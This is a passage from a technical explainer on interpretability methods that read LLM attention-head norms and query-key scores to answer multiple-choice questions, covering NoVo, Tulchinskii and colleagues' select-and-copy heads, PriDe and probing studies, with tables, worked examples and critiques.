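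With 32 layers of 32 heads, each option yields 1,024 norms, most of them between 0.5 and 3. Some heads have longer outputs for correct answers, some have shorter ones, and in most the norm has little to do with correctness. To sort them, one needs 30 labelled examples:

1. Run the model on every option of the 30 questions and record all the norms.
2. For each head, count how often the option with the largest norm is correct (argmax), and how often the option with the smallest norm is correct (argmin).
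3. Store the better of the two directions for each head, along with its accuracy.
4. Keep the heads whose accuracy reaches the 85th percentile. These are the voters.

If a head's largest norm falls on the correct option in 6 of the 30 questions and its smallest norm in 17, the head is inverted, with an accuracy of 57%. For a new question, each voter picks the option with its largest or smallest norm, according to the stored direction, and the option with the most votes wins. Here is an invented example with three voters and three options for the main material of Earth's core:

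| Voter | Picks the | basalt | iron | magma | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | largest norm | 1.10 | 1.62 | 1.35 | iron |
| 2 (inverted) | smallest norm | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.88 | iron |
| 3 | largest norm | 2.05 | 1.90 | 2.61 | magma |

Iron wins by two votes to one. Without its stored direction, voter 2 would have picked basalt, and the vote would have been a three-way tie. Adding the norms instead, and subtracting those of the inverted head, would have put magma ahead of iron, 3.08 to 2.81, because voter 3's norms vary the most. Voting gives every head the same influence, whatever the scale of its norms.

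Selecting the voters takes less than ten seconds on a data-centre GPU, and answering a question requires one run of the model per option, as in log-probability scoring. The top 15% of 1,024 heads would be 154 voters, but on Mistral-7B-Instruct the number ranged from 183 to 261 across eight datasets. This is probably because accuracy on 30 questions has only 31 possible values, so many heads tie at the cut-off.

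### What 30 questions can establish

Thirty questions are few for judging 1,024 heads. A head whose norm has nothing to do with the answer picks the correct one of four options 25% of the time. The standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{30}} \approx 0.079,$$

or about 8 points. Each head also gets two chances to look good, one per direction. About 10% of such heads would therefore reach an accuracy of 40% by luck, which is about 100 out of 1,024, and about six would reach 50%. The percentile cut-off doesn't protect against this, since it would let through the top 15% even if no head carried any information.

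Two-option datasets are harder still, because the option with the smaller norm is right whenever the one with the larger norm is wrong. The better of these two selection rules therefore always scores at least 50%, and it averages 57% for a head unrelated to the answer.

Thirty questions are enough to find most of the good heads. Suppose the cut-off is 15 correct answers out of 30. On four-option questions, a head with a true accuracy of 60% reaches it about 90% of the time, a head with 40% about 18% of the time, and a head at chance about 0.5% of the time. The voters are then much better than average as a group, although these questions aren't enough to identify which of them are good.

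*Truth Neurons* (2025) uses a stricter standard. It tests whether each neuron's contribution differs between correct and incorrect answers, and applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. NoVo would require 2,048 tests, and a head would need 19 correct answers out of 30 to pass at the usual 5% level. This standard suits claims about what a particular head does, but it isn't necessary for voting, because heads that pick at random spread their votes over all the options and mostly cancel out.

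Accuracy varied little when Ho and colleagues repeated the selection 200 times with different questions for each model and dataset. On TruthfulQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct, it stayed between 77.2% and 80.8%. The standard deviation was at most 1.7 points for all 40 combinations of model and dataset.

A variant of NoVo uses the whole training set instead of 30 questions, drops heads that do worse than chance and weights the others by accuracy. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, it raised accuracy by only about one percentage point on TruthfulQA, but from 63.4% to 71.8% on HellaSwag. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy on QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, rose from 35.4% to 52.4%. Some of the improvement may come from the weighting, but 30 questions seem to be too few for some datasets.

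### Why a vote beats its best member

Most heads are inaccurate on their own. On TruthfulQA, the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct have a mean accuracy of 37.29%, and three quarters of them are below 41.5%. The best head reaches 69.77%, but finding it requires scoring every head on the test questions. Voting reaches 78.09%, about 8 points higher, and doesn't require finding the best head.

Voting can be accurate even when each head is often wrong, because the correct option needs only more votes than each wrong option, not a majority. Suppose that each of 250 heads picks the correct option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time. The correct option then gets 100 votes on average, and each wrong option gets 50. If the heads erred independently, the correct option would almost never lose.

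The actual vote is wrong on more than a fifth of the questions, so the heads' errors are far from independent. On those questions, many heads pick the same wrong option. Ho and colleagues grouped the voters into six clusters by which questions they get wrong. Removing voters evenly from all clusters lowered accuracy less than removing one whole cluster after another. Accuracy also rose faster when the added voters came from different clusters, since heads of the same kind mostly repeat existing errors, and it levelled off at about 240 voters.

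### Large gains on some datasets and losses on others

For TruthfulQA, Ho and colleagues used ARC-Easy questions to choose which attention heads vote. They compared their method with log-probability scoring and with other methods that edit or read activations. The table gives MC1 accuracy in percent.

| Model | Log-probability | Best rival on the same model | NoVo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.48 | 49.94 | 69.16 |
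| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.27 | 58.9 | 70.13 |
| Vicuna 7B | 34.64 | 50.67 | 69.89 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 53.86 | 58.13 | 78.09 |

NoVo beat the best rival method by 19 or 20 points on three models and by 11 on Llama 2 7B Chat. It also scored 19 points above the 59.0% that Ho and colleagues list for GPT-4. Several of the rivals aim to improve the text a model writes, and Ho and colleagues don't present NoVo as a replacement for them in that role. Still, these gains are much larger than the 3 points that Li and colleagues got from editing heads. NoVo used no labels from TruthfulQA, although heads chosen on ARC-Easy may still respond to patterns that mark TruthfulQA's correct answers regardless of the question.

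NoVo beat log-probability scoring in all 38 of TruthfulQA's categories. Its accuracy was lowest, at just under 30%, on questions about people or things that share a name with something more famous. There the vote usually favoured an answer about the famous namesake. Reading the heads doesn't help much when the model has little information about the right person or thing.

On nine other datasets, Ho and colleagues chose the voters on 30 questions from each dataset's own training set. The results are much less even:

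| Dataset | Options | Log-probability, Mistral | NoVo, Mistral | Change across four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO v2 (dialogues) | 4 | 38.52 | 73.52 | +21.3 to +35.0 |
| CosmosQA (causes in stories) | 4 | 31.69 | 67.57 | +13.2 to +35.9 |
| QASC (science) | 8 | 31.53 | 66.09 | +6.5 to +34.6 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 3 | 46.93 | 70.68 | +9.4 to +23.8 |
| SWAG (what happens next) | 4 | 63.31 | 69.65 | +0.4 to +7.9 |
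| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (yes or no) | 2 | 61.90 | 62.02 | +0.1 to +2.1 |
| CICERO v1 (dialogues) | 5 | 40.25 | 46.09 | −8.8 to +5.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 2 | 76.39 | 76.66 | −5.1 to +0.3 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 4 | 75.28 | 63.35 | −11.9 to +8.2 |

Gains over the log-probability baseline are largest on datasets where that baseline is not far above chance. It already does well on PIQA and HellaSwag. HellaSwag's task is close to what a language model learns to do in training, so another signal has less to add. Noisy selection of heads may also hurt results on the two-option datasets.

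Ho and colleagues looked at PIQA questions that NoVo got wrong and log-probability scoring got right. In one, the correct completion for "a bucket" is "can hold paint" and the wrong one is "can hold acid". Both are possible, but the first is more typical. They conclude that NoVo does poorly when the right answer depends on a stereotype. This is plausible, since typical phrases tend to have high probabilities, but the evidence is a handful of examples. They also found that NoVo chose unpredictably between options with the same meaning, such as "no" and "no, it is not".

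NoVo's advantage over other methods is small on general knowledge. With Llama 2 7B Chat, it scored 47.13% on MMLU and 68.51% on ARC, compared with 46.02% and 67.29% for the best other method. Ho and colleagues also compared NoVo with PriDe, which corrects letter prompting for the model's preference for certain letters. Across three models and three datasets, NoVo scored higher in six of nine comparisons, with differences ranging from −2.2 to +4.2 points.

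NoVo scored 97.81% on a multiple-choice version of TriviaQA. That seems higher than a 7-billion-parameter model could score from factual knowledge alone, so the wrong options may differ from the right ones in some way other than correctness.

### What a norm measures

A head's output is long when most of its attention weight falls on tokens whose values are long and point in similar directions, and short when the values are small or cancel out. Many heads put most of their weight on an "attention sink", a token (often the first in the text) that attracts attention despite carrying little meaning. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes how this can switch a head off. In a small experiment from the paper, a single head was trained to produce a null output for some tokens and a normal output for others. It learned to direct attention from the first group to a token with a value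 close to zero.

A small norm therefore usually means that the head adds little for this input. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this by setting heads' outputs to zero while 14 models answered MMLU questions. On average, they could remove about 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, and in most models a small average norm was the best criterion for choosing which heads to remove. These results support using the norm to measure how active a head is, but they don't explain why activity should depend on whether an answer is correct.

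Based on plots of individual voters, Ho and colleagues propose sorting them into two types. Type 1 voters attend mainly to full stops and the end of the text, which Ho and colleagues interpret as measuring whether a statement is complete. Type 2 voters attend to associations between particular words, such as "can" and "fly". In their examples, the norm is up to 83% higher for the correct answer than for a wrong one at tokens where a true statement is complete or a relevant association appears.

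This account explains why norms rise for correct answers, but not why many voters are inverted and choose the answer with the smallest norm. In tests by Ho and colleagues, these argmin voters were at least as useful as argmax voters. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 76.74% on TruthfulQA with only argmin voters, compared with 72.58% with only argmax voters. Argmin voters also did slightly better with both Llama 2 models.

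Their ablation of the final full stop is a more direct test. They removed it from the inputs and measured the change in accuracy on eight datasets:

| Dataset | Type 1 / type 2 voters | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| QASC | 209 / 51 | −34.87 |
| TruthfulQA | 165 / 86 | −25.34 |
| CosmosQA | 131 / 96 | −17.05 |
| HellaSwag | 147 / 51 | −16.21 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 60 / 178 | −0.04 |
| CICERO v2 | 140 / 121 | 0 |
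| SIQA | 75 / 147 | 0 |
| PIQA | 64 / 119 | 0 |

Subtracting these large losses from the original scores leaves about 53% on TruthfulQA and 31% on QASC, almost the same as log-probability scoring, so the method's entire gain over log-probability scoring on these two datasets depends on a punctuation mark.

Ho and colleagues take this as support for their account, since the datasets with more type 1 voters generally lose more. CICERO v2 is an exception, because it has a majority of type 1 voters but no loss. The zeros are also odd, because removing the last token changes which activations the method reads, so at least a few of the roughly 2,000 questions in each of these datasets should get a different answer. The simplest explanation is that the inputs for these datasets had no final full stop to remove, in which case the zeros aren't evidence about type 2 voters.

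The full stop could also matter simply because it makes every option end in the same token, so that differences between the norms come from the preceding text. If one option ends in "iron" and another in "quartz", the norms also reflect the difference between those two words. Tulchinskii and colleagues avoid this by reading each option at the line break after it. If this explains the result, the ablation doesn't show that heads use the full stop to detect whether a true statement is complete. Choosing new voting heads for inputs without full stops would show how much of the loss remains.

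Norms of vectors other than the head's output are also informative, at least on TruthfulQA. When Ho and colleagues applied the same procedure to a cruder signal, the norms of the queries at the last token, Mistral-7B-Instruct still scored 71.60% on TruthfulQA, but only 54.62% on PIQA, where guessing gets 50%. Armstrong and colleagues scale each residual-stream vector to length 1 before scoring and still reach 72% to 81% on TruthfulQA with 50 labelled examples. This scaling removes differences in the vectors' norms, but their directions can still depend on how active each head was.

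### Recall as a rival explanation

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal signals of this kind mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. They had Llama 3 8B complete factual statements and split its errors into those that draw on a strong association with the subject, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", and those that draw on almost nothing, such as an error about an obscure person.

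They measured the norm of what attention carries from the subject's tokens to the last token. In the middle layers, this norm was about as large for errors based on associations as for correct answers, and much smaller for other errors. Their definition partly guarantees this result, because they defined the first group as errors that change a lot when the model can't attend to the subject. However, probes on the last token's activations showed the same contrast, distinguishing correct answers from errors not based on associations with an AUROC of 0.93, but from errors based on associations with only 0.69.

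If head norms worked this way, NoVo should do well when the wrong options are unrelated to the question and badly when they are tempting. Its failures on famous namesakes fit this, but its overall result on TruthfulQA doesn't, since most of the wrong options there are popular misconceptions with strong associations. Either some voting heads respond to more than recall, or they pick up another difference between TruthfulQA's correct and incorrect answers. The two experiments are also not quite comparable, because Cheang and colleagues combined all the heads in a layer and looked at answers the model had produced, while NoVo picks individual heads and compares answers written by someone else.

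### Whether the method is zero-shot

Ho and colleagues describe their results as zero-shot and, on their summary slide, call the method "training-free and tuning-free". Both terms have some basis, because the prompt contains no solved examples and the model's weights stay fixed. But the method uses the answers to the 30 questions to determine which heads vote and in which direction, so it involves a simple form of supervised learning, though without gradients.

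Ho and colleagues also used labels earlier, to tune the method's two settings. They chose 30 questions and the 85th percentile after trying combinations on 200 labelled questions from each of several datasets. These questions were separate from the test questions, so direct overlap does not inflate the reported scores.

How much this matters depends on where the labels come from. For TruthfulQA they come from another dataset, so the result is close to zero-shot because it uses no examples of the task. For the other nine datasets they come from the task itself. The source of the labels can make a large difference. With full training sets and Mistral-7B-Instruct, voters chosen on SWAG scored 74.19% on SWAG, while voters chosen on ARC-Easy scored 59.66% on it. "Few-shot selection" would be a more accurate name than "zero-shot", and a fair comparison would give competing methods the same 30 labelled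 examples.

### A replication and a successor

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, reran NoVo on seven models. The method replicates well with Llama 2 7B Chat, where their results are within 1 point of the original on nine of ten datasets and about 3 points lower on PIQA. It also works on newer models, though not equally well on all of them. On TruthfulQA, it raised accuracy from 35.74% to 68.67% with Qwen3-4B, but only from 42.96% to 58.63% with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It also lowered the Llama 3.1 model's accuracy on PIQA by almost 10 points.

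Their criticism of NoVo is that a norm is a coarse signal, because it compresses a head's whole output into one number. Their own method, TruthV, looks at smaller units in the feed-forward network. The output of that network is a sum

$$m = \sum_i k_i v_i,$$

where each $v_i$ is a fixed vector and $k_i$ is a number that depends on the input. TruthV tests each $k_i$ on 30 labelled questions, keeps the 0.1% of units whose largest $k_i$ most often falls on the correct option, and takes a vote. (A second version uses the smallest values and does about as well.) Averaged over the ten datasets, the first version beat NoVo by 6 to 10 points on every model.

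On TruthfulQA, however, NoVo scored slightly higher than TruthV with Qwen3-4B and 6 points higher with Llama 2 13B Chat. With Gemma 2 9B, Liu and colleagues report 79.68% for TruthV and 78.09% for NoVo, but Ho and colleagues had already reported 79.68% for NoVo on that model. Combining the two methods on Gemma 2 2B gave worse results than TruthV alone.

Luck is a bigger problem for TruthV, because Llama 2 7B has about 350,000 of these units. On four-option questions, almost 1,000 units unrelated to the answer would get at least 15 of 30 right by chance, and the method keeps only about 350. Liu and colleagues' best units reach 35.1% on 1,000 QASC questions, and they calculate that the probability of doing this by guessing is about $6 \times 10^{-76}$. This is strong evidence that informative units exist, but it applies to selection on large training sets, not on 30 questions.

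Selecting units with the full training sets instead of 30 questions raised average accuracy over nine datasets by about 2 points on Gemma 2 2B and about 10 on Llama 3.2 3B. The comparison slightly favours the full training sets, because the researchers picked the best number of units for each dataset only in that condition. Even so, the 10-point gain suggests that on some models, selecting with 30 questions includes many unsuitable units.

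To test whether the units respond to content, Liu and colleagues replaced every noun with a placeholder. TruthV's average accuracy on Gemma 2 2B fell from 70.33% to 43.57%. Guessing would score about 29%. Accuracy dropped almost to chance on QASC but was still 55.08% on TruthfulQA.

One of their observations probably applies to head norms too. On PIQA, they took the unit that was best at choosing answers and pooled its values over all questions. The values for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily, because each question shifts both up or down together. Within a question, the correct answer still tended to have the higher value. A threshold or an AUROC computed over the whole dataset would make such a unit look nearly useless, but comparing the options of one question removes the shift. The shift also limits NoVo to cases with several candidate answers, since a norm of 1.6 means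 little on its own.

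## Matching queries and keys in a single attention head

NoVo runs the model on each option separately and combines the votes of a few hundred heads. Tulchinskii and colleagues put all the options in one prompt, as in letter prompting, and read the answer from a single head. Their paper first appeared in October 2024, and a later version covers 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, the method raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 33.5% to 60.9%. Gains on MMLU were much smaller, and adding one solved example to the prompt helped Llama 2 7B more than the method did.

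### The query-key score

For one attention head, take the query at the last token of the prompt, $q_N$, and the key at the line break after each option, $k_{t_i}$. The query-key score of option $i$ is their dot product,

$$S_i = q_N \cdot k_{t_i},$$

and the option with the largest score is the answer. This takes one run of the model, which could even stop at the layer that contains the head.

Attention weights come from nearly the same product, but with the queries and keys rotated according to their position:

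$$q_N \cdot R\big((t_i - N)\,\theta\big)\, k_{t_i},$$

where $R$ is a rotation and $\theta$ the angle per token. (In a head with 128 numbers, this happens to 64 pairs of numbers, each with its own $\theta$.) The rotation helps a model keep track of word order, but here it makes the score depend on where an option stands in the list. Tulchinskii and colleagues therefore use the query and key from before the rotation.

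In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, let the query be $(2, 0)$ and let the rotation turn each key clockwise by 6° for every token between it and the end of the prompt:

| Option | Key | Tokens from the end | Score without rotation | Score with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. basalt | (0.5, 0.2) | 14 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B. iron | (1.5, 0.0) | 10 | **3.0** | 1.50 |
| C. magma | (1.0, 0.5) | 6 | 2.0 | **2.21** |
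| D. quartz | (0.3, 0.4) | 2 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

Iron has the highest score without rotation. Rotation turns iron's key by 60°, which halves its score, and magma then has the highest score. If iron and quartz swapped places but kept their keys, iron would score 2.93 with rotation, again the highest.

Leaving out the rotation in one head doesn't remove every effect of position. The query and key are computed from the residual stream, which includes the outputs of earlier layers that did use rotation. The label before each option can also influence the key. In Llama 2 7B, one of the best heads (head 24 in layer 14) was right on 58.5% of the MMLU questions whose correct answer was B, but only 14.4% of those where it was D.

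The rotation also seems to affect accuracy less than one might expect. Tulchinskii and colleagues tested a variant that uses the model's actual attention weights. With Llama 2 7B, the variant averaged 43.9% over four datasets and prompts with zero to five solved examples, compared with 44.3% for the query-key score. The choice of token matters more. The line break and the full stop after an option worked best, while averaging over all the option's tokens gave poor results.

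### Two options that are never correct

Tulchinskii and colleagues add two options to every question, E ("I don't know") and F ("None of the above"), which are never correct. These options are meant to absorb the model's uncertainty, but they also help distinguish heads that respond to the options' meaning from heads that don't. On four-option questions, a head that always picks the last option and a head that picks at random are both right 25% of the time. With E and F added, accuracy falls to almost 0% for the head that picks the last option and about 17% for the head that picks at random, while it stays roughly the same for a head that responds to meaning.

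The extra options also make letter prompting harder, since the model can now choose either of two answers that are always wrong. Tulchinskii and colleagues say this is the main reason their baselines are lower than the accuracies the models' developers report. On HaluDialogue, a set of dialogues with four possible replies, letter prompting with Llama 2 7B scored 21.1%, while always answering A would have scored about 25%. Part of the reported gain therefore comes from the extra options lowering the baseline.

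### Choosing the head

Most of a model's heads are not useful for choosing answers this way. The standard way to find a good one is to compute every head's scores on 500 labelled examples, 5% of the 10,000 questions taken from each dataset, and keep the most accurate head. The other 9,500 questions are used for testing. With 500 examples, the measured accuracy of a head that performs at chance has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 8 for the 30 examples in NoVo.

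One can also rank heads using an artificial task, in which each question asks which option corresponds to a word such as "optimal" and the correct option repeats the word. This requires the ability to find the matching option but no other knowledge. In Llama 2 7B, several of the best heads on this task are also among the best on real questions, but head 8 in layer 8 does well only on the artificial task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the task is too easy to rank the heads, because at least 30 of them score 98.5% or more.

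The third way, HeadScore, needs questions but no answers. It is a product of two factors:

$$\text{HeadScore} = A \times V.$$

$A$ is the total attention that the last token gives to the line breaks after the options, averaged over questions. The head's choice on a question is the option it attends to most, and $V$ is the share of questions on which that choice differs from its most common one. A head that puts 60% of its attention on the line breaks and makes its most common choice on 30% of questions scores $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, while a head that always chooses F scores zero because $V = 0$.

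Neither factor depends on which option is correct, so a head that attended to options at random would get a high HeadScore despite being useless. Such heads don't seem to be a problem in practice. The two heads of Llama 2 7B with the highest HeadScores on real questions are among the four that are most reliably accurate when judged with labels. In Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the head with the highest HeadScore was also accurate on all four datasets.

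Without labels, the loss in accuracy depends on which of the high-ranking heads one chooses. On MMLU with Llama 2 7B, the head chosen with labels scored 33.6% without examples in the prompt and 42.7% with five. Heads 24 and 20 in layer 14 rank high by all three criteria. Head 24 did as well as the head chosen with labels, scoring 33.6% and 43.0%, but head 20 scored 31.4% and 37.6%, about 2 and 5 points lower. On the other datasets except HaluDialogue, these two heads came close to the ones chosen with labels.

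Heads may transfer less well when the task changes more. In *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, the same group (Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to logic puzzles, with the query at the word "true" or "false" and the key at the end of the statement. They chose heads on one dataset and tested them on two others. Three of five heads in a 7-billion-parameter model beat the model's output by about 10 points or more on most of the first new dataset, but another head was right only 24% to 34% of the time. That is far worse than guessing on a true/false task, so the head still responded to the answer but with the sign reversed. They recommend choosing heads with at least 400 labelled questions, balanced so that the form of a question doesn't give away the answer.

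### Gains in accuracy and permutation accuracy

Tulchinskii and colleagues also report permutation accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly both with the options in their original order and with the options randomly reordered. A model that always answers A has an accuracy of 25% but a permutation accuracy of only about 6%, because the correct option has to be A in both orders. The table gives accuracy in percent, with permutation accuracy in brackets, for prompts without examples.

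| Dataset | Llama 3 8B, letter prompting | Llama 3 8B, query-key | Llama 3 70B, letter prompting | Llama 3 70B, query-key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.3 (50.4) | 61.0 (51.5) | 75.3 (68.8) | 74.5 (66.0) |
| CosmosQA | 54.9 (39.3) | 70.6 (60.9) | 82.0 (75.7) | 87.6 (81.7) |
| HellaSwag | 33.5 (15.8) | 60.9 (50.8) | 82.5 (76.1) | 82.1 (75.2) |
| HaluDialogue | 46.6 (29.1) | 52.3 (36.7) | 44.3 (33.5) | 67.8 (57.9) |

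As with the smaller model, reading a head instead of using the output raises Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, from 59.1% to 62.5% on MMLU and from 39.2% to 64.0% on HellaSwag. The 70-billion-parameter model does well on HellaSwag through its output, and reading a head adds nothing. The same model gains more than 23 points on HaluDialogue, however, so size alone doesn't determine whether reading a head helps.

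Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that MMLU is difficult for the method because it tests general knowledge, while the score mostly reflects how the question relates to the options. A single head can also be more sensitive to the order of the options than the model's output is. With Llama 2 70B on MMLU, using the head instead of the output lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 56.7%, but permutation accuracy fell further, from 48.5% to 39.2%.

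A net gain hides a good many new errors. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Tulchinskii and colleagues counted how often the head and the output disagreed about the correct answer:

| Dataset | Only the head is right | Only the output is right | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.99% | 6.07% | 1.92 |
| CosmosQA | 8.64% | 2.64% | 6.00 |
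| HellaSwag | 5.91% | 5.26% | 0.65 |
| HaluDialogue | 15.07% | 6.44% | 8.63 |

On CosmosQA, the head was right on nearly half of the questions that the model's output got wrong. On HellaSwag, the head was right and the output wrong about as often as the reverse, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056).

Much of the query-key score's advantage seems to come from models that handle the multiple-choice format poorly. When Tulchinskii and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on each dataset, the accuracy of letter prompting without examples rose from 31.1% to 86.3% on CosmosQA and from 21.1% to 92.3% on HaluDialogue. The query-key score then did slightly worse than letter prompting on both datasets and on MMLU. It also lowered accuracy in several tests of the smallest Qwen2.5 models, which already handle letter prompting well for their size. The researchers suspect that Qwen's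 developers trained these models heavily on multiple-choice questions.

The fine-tuned model is also the clearest example of the head remaining accurate when the model's output does not. Adding one solved example to the prompt lowered its letter-prompting accuracy on HaluDialogue from 92.3% to 47.4%, while the query-key score fell only from 90.5% to 85.8%. The example apparently disrupted how the model turned its choice into a letter, but had little effect on which option the head matched.

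### Select-and-copy heads

Tulchinskii and colleagues call the useful heads select-and-copy heads. On their account, such a head attends from the last token of the prompt to the line break after the chosen option and copies information back. These heads are mostly in the middle layers, roughly 12 to 21 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, which fits other evidence that models select an option before they attach its letter.

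A head's high accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses it, since the head could reflect a choice made elsewhere. To test this, the researchers set the outputs of the ten best heads to zero in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models' accuracy fell sharply on most datasets, sometimes below chance. Zeroing ten random heads from the middle layers reduced accuracy much less. The selected heads therefore contribute to the letter the model gives.

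The ablation doesn't show what the selected heads contribute, because a head that only passes on which option was chosen would be just as necessary as one that compares the options. The result is also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, where removing the selected heads was in some cases about as harmful as removing random ones. The researchers suggest that other heads may take part in the decision after further training.

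Sun, Kong and colleagues provide more specific evidence in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026). They took questions that a model answered correctly until they added a passage arguing for a wrong option. With the passage in the prompt, they replaced one head's output with its output on a neutral prompt and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. A few middle-layer heads accounted for most of the effect in each of four model families. In Llama 3, head 24 in layer 17 had the strongest effect.

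This head's outputs fall into four clusters, one for each option. The option tokens already contain the same four-way code before the head reads them, and the head copies it almost unchanged. The cosine similarity between what it would copy from an option and its usual output for that option is above 0.99. So the head's contribution depends on where it attends, which the query-key score measures, rather than on computing the answer from what it reads.

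A head can be more accurate than the model's output because later layers can add a preference for certain letters after the head has picked out the correct option. Using the head's query-key score can avoid such later errors, but not errors that arise before the head. For example, a persuasive passage redirects the head's attention to the wrong option, so the score will probably be wrong too.

Heads also differ in how much they depend on the labels. When Tulchinskii and colleagues replaced A to D with other symbols in the artificial task, the four best heads of Llama 2 7B became less accurate, while those of Llama 3 8B were more stable. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in models that answer questions about images. Accuracy was higher with label sets for which copying heads attended more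 decisively to one label. The correlation was 0.93, but it is based on only four or five label sets.

### Solved examples and PriDe

Two simpler remedies for a model that handles the multiple-choice format badly are to put solved examples in the prompt or to correct the model's preference for certain labels. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measures this preference and introduces PriDe, a method for correcting it. Moving every correct answer on MMLU to A raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

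A model could favour option A because of its letter or because it comes first. To separate these causes, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, and in another test removed them. They measured the bias as the spread in accuracy between questions with different correct letters. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this spread was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of the bias came from the letters. In some other models, position also mattered.

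PriDe assumes that the probability of a label is proportional to the product of two factors, a prior preference for the label $d_i$ and the model's belief in the option that stands there. To estimate the prior, it runs a small share of the questions, for example 5%, with the options rotated through all $n$ positions. Every option then appears exactly once under every label, so when one averages the log-probabilities of a label over the rotations, the beliefs contribute the same amount to each label and only the preference differs:

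$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{rotations}} \log P(d_i)\Big).$$

PriDe averages this prior over the sampled questions and divides the label probabilities of all remaining questions by it. Suppose a model gives A 0.11, B 0.30, C 0.41 and D 0.08, and its prior is 0.2 for A, B and D but 0.4 for C. Division gives 0.55, 1.50, 1.03 and 0.40, so the answer changes from C to B. PriDe requires no labelled examples, whereas the standard query-key method needs 500.

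The next table compares the methods on Llama 2 7B, with E and F included. It gives accuracy in percent with no solved examples in the prompt and with five.

| Dataset | Letter prompting, 0 | PriDe, 0 | Query-key, 0 | Letter prompting, 5 | PriDe, 5 | Query-key, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.7 | 15.5 | 33.6 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| CosmosQA | 31.1 | 15.2 | 41.4 | 54.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 |
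| HellaSwag | 26.5 | 17.8 | 33.0 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 42.3 |
| HaluDialogue | 21.1 | 3.0 | 37.1 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 42.8 |

On MMLU, one solved example raises the accuracy of letter prompting to 39.1%, and with two or more, letter prompting is more accurate than the query-key score. On the other three datasets, the query-key score is still 6 to 8 points more accurate with five examples.

PriDe does badly without solved examples, probably in large part because of the extra options, E and F. The correct answers are spread evenly over A to D, so always picking A would score about 25%. PriDe scores 3.0% on HaluDialogue, so it must be choosing E or F most of the time. If the model rarely gives those labels, their prior is small, and dividing by it inflates their scores.

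With five examples in the prompt, PriDe ties with the query-key score on MMLU and is slightly ahead on CosmosQA. Its permutation accuracy on MMLU is also higher (28.9% versus 24.0%), as expected from a method designed to remove a preference for certain labels. With only the four real options, PriDe does better when the prompt contains examples, but the query-key score is still ahead without them.

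Scoring each option separately by its log-probability is a stronger baseline than letter prompting. In a test by Tulchinskii and colleagues with four options and no solved examples, this method beat the query-key score on all four datasets. It led by 2 or 3 points on three of them and by 14 on HellaSwag (52% to 38%). The query-key score's large gains over letter prompting on HellaSwag therefore partly reflect a prompt format that suits this dataset poorly. With five solved examples, the query-key score led by 2 points on CosmosQA but still trailed by 10 on HellaSwag.

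## When a model settles on an option and when it attaches the letter

Letter prompting requires a model to pick an option and produce its letter. The query-key score can help when only the second step goes wrong. Wong and colleagues looked for where in the prompt each step happens. They ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 four-option questions from ARC-Easy and on 100 colour questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" The colour questions contain their own answers, so the multiple-choice format is the only difficulty. Every prompt ends in "Answer: (", so the next token is the letter.

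### Probes at each option and after the last one

The first probe reads the residual stream at the line break after each option and predicts whether the model will choose that option. It does poorly in early layers, improves through the middle layers and stays accurate to the end. A probe trained on ARC-Easy and applied to the colour questions without retraining always gave the chosen option the highest score in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen. The right colour repeats a word from the question, so a probe that only detected whether an option matches the question would do just as well, which makes the perfect transfer a little less impressive.

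The second probe takes a single vector and gives each of the four options a score. Wong and colleagues trained it separately at the line break after the last option and at the tokens of "Answer: (". At the line break, the model's choice becomes readable in the middle layers, before the model has processed the word "Answer". At the answer tokens, the choice is hard to read until the late layers, where the probe's accuracy rises steeply.

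Both probes are trained to predict the model's choices. If the model wrongly picks magma as the main material of Earth's core, the training label is magma, and a perfect probe would output magma too. High accuracy therefore shows where in the network a decision is present, but not whether the decision is correct. The paper's notation at one point defines the label as the correct option, but its descriptions of both probes use the model's choice. On questions this easy, the two are probably the same most of the time.

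### Shuffling the letters

In an ordinary prompt the second option always has the letter B, so a probe that outputs "B" could be reading either the option's position or its letter. Wong and colleagues separated the two as follows:

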